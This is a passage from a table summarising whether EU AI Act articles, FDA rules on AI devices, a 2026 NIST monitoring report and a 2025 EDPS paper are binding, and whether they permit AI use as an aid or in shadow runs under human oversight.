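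| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding, from the amended dates | Permits as an aid; people must oversee |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Binding on providers who test under it | Permits shadow runs, under conditions |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding on providers | Permits as a way to monitor |
| FDA rules on AI devices | Binding on manufacturers | Permits; no duty for hospitals |
| NIST's 2026 monitoring report | None | No requirement |
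| EDPS paper of September 2025 | None | No requirement |
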